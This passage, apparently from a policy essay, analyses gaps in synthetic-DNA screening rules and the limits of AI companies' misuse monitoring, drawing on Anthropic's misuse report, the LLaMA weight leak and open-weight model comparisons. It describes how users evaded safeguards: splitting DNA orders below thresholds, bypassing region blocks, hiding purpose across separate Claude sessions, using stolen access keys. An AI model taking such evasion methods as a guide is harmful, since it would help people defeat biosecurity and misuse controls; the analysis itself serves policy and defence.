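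The policy's main gap is that it applies only to buyers who take federal money, which someone planning an attack can avoid. NTI notes that suppliers with both federally funded and private customers may decide to screen everyone, but nothing requires them to. Suppliers with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening. The policy could still protect the public indirectly if most suppliers find it easier to use one procedure for all orders.

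王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese summary of reporting by *Science*, describes other gaps. Esvelt warned that someone could get around the 50-nucleotide threshold by ordering many shorter pieces from several suppliers. Gigi Gronvall said that the rules cover only new benchtop machines, which must refuse any job that a verified screening program hasn't authorised. Laboratories already own many older machines, and the policy encourages but doesn't require manufacturers to buy these back or offer a trade-in. Gronvall also said that scientists can alter existing DNA without synthesising it from scratch, which is another uncontrolled route.

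Even so, Esvelt thinks the policy will make misuse harder, and the biologist Drew Endy called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress. But Endy worries that NIST has a lot to do in a short time without assured funding.

Only Congress can extend the duty to screen to every American supplier. NTI wants legislators to combine two existing bills into one covering all suppliers and machine manufacturers, including their foreign sales. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) describes an open letter supporting mandatory screening, signed by the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and by leaders of companies that make synthetic DNA. The DNA companies have a commercial reason to want mandatory screening, because careful suppliers compete with others that save money by not screening.

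An American screening law would not cover foreign suppliers that don't sell to Americans. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that foreign suppliers may adopt screening to keep access to the American market, and notes parallel efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand. More suppliers could therefore start screening without a treaty, though those that already avoid scrutiny are probably the least likely to do so.

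### What AI companies can see

A company that hosts an AI model can monitor what people ask the model to do. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers misuse the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic's investigators look into suspicious activity, try to identify who is responsible, ban the accounts and use what they learn to improve the safeguards.

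Five of the cases involved biology. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* describes them as dual-use research that could help someone develop a weapon. The users were working scientists who wanted help enhancing pathogens or toxins. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic says it blocked state-sponsored attempts to use Claude for bioweapons research* (2026), the users had bypassed controls that block access from certain regions.

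Anthropic did not claim that the scientists meant to hurt anyone. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reports that the company withheld their names, institutions and countries, partly because it was unsure of their aims. Some headlines went further than the evidence, such as Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research*, which presents those aims as established.

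*Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (Ortutay, 2026) describes a user who wanted help writing a grant application. The proposed research would have altered chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes fever and severe pain, in ways that affected how it spreads and evades immunity. Anthropic's systems blocked the request, though the company acknowledged that such work could lead to better vaccines as well as a more dangerous virus.

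Hiding one's country is weak evidence of a plan to build a weapon, because a scientist in an excluded country has to hide it to use Claude for anything, including a harmless statistics problem. The scientific content of a request isn't conclusive evidence of intent either, because a vaccine researcher and a weapons developer might ask for the same mutation.

Even an accurate monitor would mostly flag innocent people if few users mean harm and their requests look like legitimate work. As an invented example, suppose 10,000 biologists ask about making pathogens more dangerous, and ten of them intend to hurt someone. A monitor that flags 90% of the ten and 2% of the others would flag nine dangerous users and about 200 harmless ones. Only about 4% of the people it flagged would be dangerous.

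Anthropic says it erred on the side of caution in the biology cases. That is reasonable when the possible harm is a pandemic, and losing an AI assistant is a much smaller burden than losing permission to do an experiment. The chikungunya applicant could still write the proposal without Claude. But the burden will grow as scientists come to depend on AI, and Anthropic has tightened its biology restrictions in newer models.

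In the chikungunya case, a use control had also started to work like a research control, but with less information about the research. If an American university sought federal money for the same project, officials and experts would examine the whole proposal, the laboratory and the plan for reducing risk. Anthropic's safeguards relied on what the user typed and what the company knew about the account. Companies could reduce this problem by letting institutions vouch for their scientists and by accepting an existing government approval as evidence of a legitimate purpose.

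Identity checks would not prevent all misuse. Anthropic describes a criminal who broke into and extorted two companies, and who claimed to have also collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting flaws to them. The same person acted as a legitimate security researcher and a thief at different times. Another attacker in the same criminal network used a stolen access key for about three weeks, so the activity appeared to come from a genuine customer.

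### How much monitoring stops

The weapons cases in the same report show how attackers get past monitoring. A group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. Anthropic says its safeguards blocked many of the group's requests but not all. The group hid the software's purpose and spread the work across separate sessions so that no single conversation revealed the whole project. It test-fired a guided rocket, which apparently failed, and went back to Claude within hours to find out why.

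Anthropic eventually banned one group's accounts, but the group had already built a simulation toolkit that worked without Claude. In a separate case, a Chinese military researcher used Claude alongside another model on a private network. The group and the researcher could each continue at least part of their work after losing access to Claude.

However, these users kept returning to Claude despite the blocks and the risk of exposure, presumably because it was better or more convenient than what they could run themselves. Switching therefore has drawbacks, and a ban can slow someone down even when it doesn't stop them.

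Nobody can calculate a detection rate from such a report, because it contains only the misuse that Anthropic noticed. It also describes the most notable cases, not a representative sample. Only one case, which was about copying a model's abilities, involved Anthropic's most capable models. That could mean that the stronger safeguards on those models work, that attackers avoid those models, or that some misuse of them went unnoticed. Independent testers could estimate the detection rate by sending disguised harmful requests and counting how many the company catches, as the MIT team did with DNA suppliers.

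### Leaks and open-weight models

Once attackers have their own copy of a model, its developer can't monitor how they use it. In February 2023 Meta released LLaMA, a family of language models, to researchers who applied for access and agreed to a non-commercial licence. About a week later, someone posted the weights on the forum 4chan. Hobbyists were soon running the smaller versions on laptops. Meta could ask websites to remove the files, but it couldn't recover the copies people had already downloaded. That July it released the next version, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download.

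Meta restricted LLaMA to approved researchers but sent each of them a full copy, so one dishonest or careless recipient was enough to end the restriction for everybody. If 1,000 people each had a 0.1% chance of leaking the files, the chance of at least one leak would be about 63%. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers, as Anthropic does, avoids this risk, although someone could still steal them.

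Attackers can also wait for a developer to openly release a comparable model. The UK's AI Security Institute, which Mosk cites, found that two leading Chinese open-weight models performed about as well on hacking tasks as American models released four to seven months earlier. Defenders in Landolt and colleagues' simulation typically did best with a head start of 11 to 25 weeks, or about three to six months. The lag between models may therefore give defenders just about enough time, but it leaves little room for slow repairs.

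The gap between open and closed models looks smaller in some tests. Heldt and colleagues tested several models on software flaws whose solutions weren't public. The open-weight model GLM-5.3 scored 0.593 out of 1 for attacks, almost the same as Claude Opus 5 at 0.600. The test covered only five software environments and didn't include Mythos Preview. In another test, cited by Mosk, Mythos Preview scored 57.2 and the earlier GLM-5.2 only 21.4. Open models seem to have caught up with some commercial products sooner than with the most tightly restricted models.

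A new open-weight model raises the switching term in the formula, which is the share of refused attackers who can find a substitute. Suppose coverage is still 90% and detection 80%. If switching is 20%, the control blocks about 58% of misuse. If a new open model raises switching to 80%, the control blocks only about 14%, even though the company's safeguards haven't changed. Restricting a model is therefore most useful while that model is clearly more capable than the alternatives, and regulators would need to review the restriction whenever a comparable model appears.

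Open models also help defenders. GLM-5.3 had the highest repair score of the seven systems in that part of Heldt and colleagues' study, ahead of Opus 5. Anyone can run it on private code without applying to a company for access or showing a company the code. This could matter a lot to a hospital or a small software project that no access programme has selected.

### Defenders in excluded countries

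All of Glasswing's launch partners were American. In June 2026 Anthropic extended access to roughly 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, but still excluded firms in China and Russia. Mosk compares this to an export control set by a private company, because it leaves some countries' software with more unrepaired flaws than others'.

There is a security argument for excluding Chinese firms. Chinese law requires them to report flaws in their products to the government within two days and restricts what they can share abroad. If they used Mythos Preview to find thousands of flaws, Chinese officials would learn about them before most users could install a fix.

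But leaving those flaws in place also endangers people elsewhere. Mosk finds that the flaws attackers exploit in Chinese products are mostly in routers and cameras, which criminals combine into large networks of infected devices. They can use such a network to attack a hospital in any country. Anthropic could reduce the danger without giving Chinese firms the model, by having approved researchers examine widely used Chinese products and report flaws to the manufacturers. Independent researchers whom Glasswing displaced from American software already seem to have reported more flaws in Chinese products as well, though Mosk's estimate is based on only a few people.
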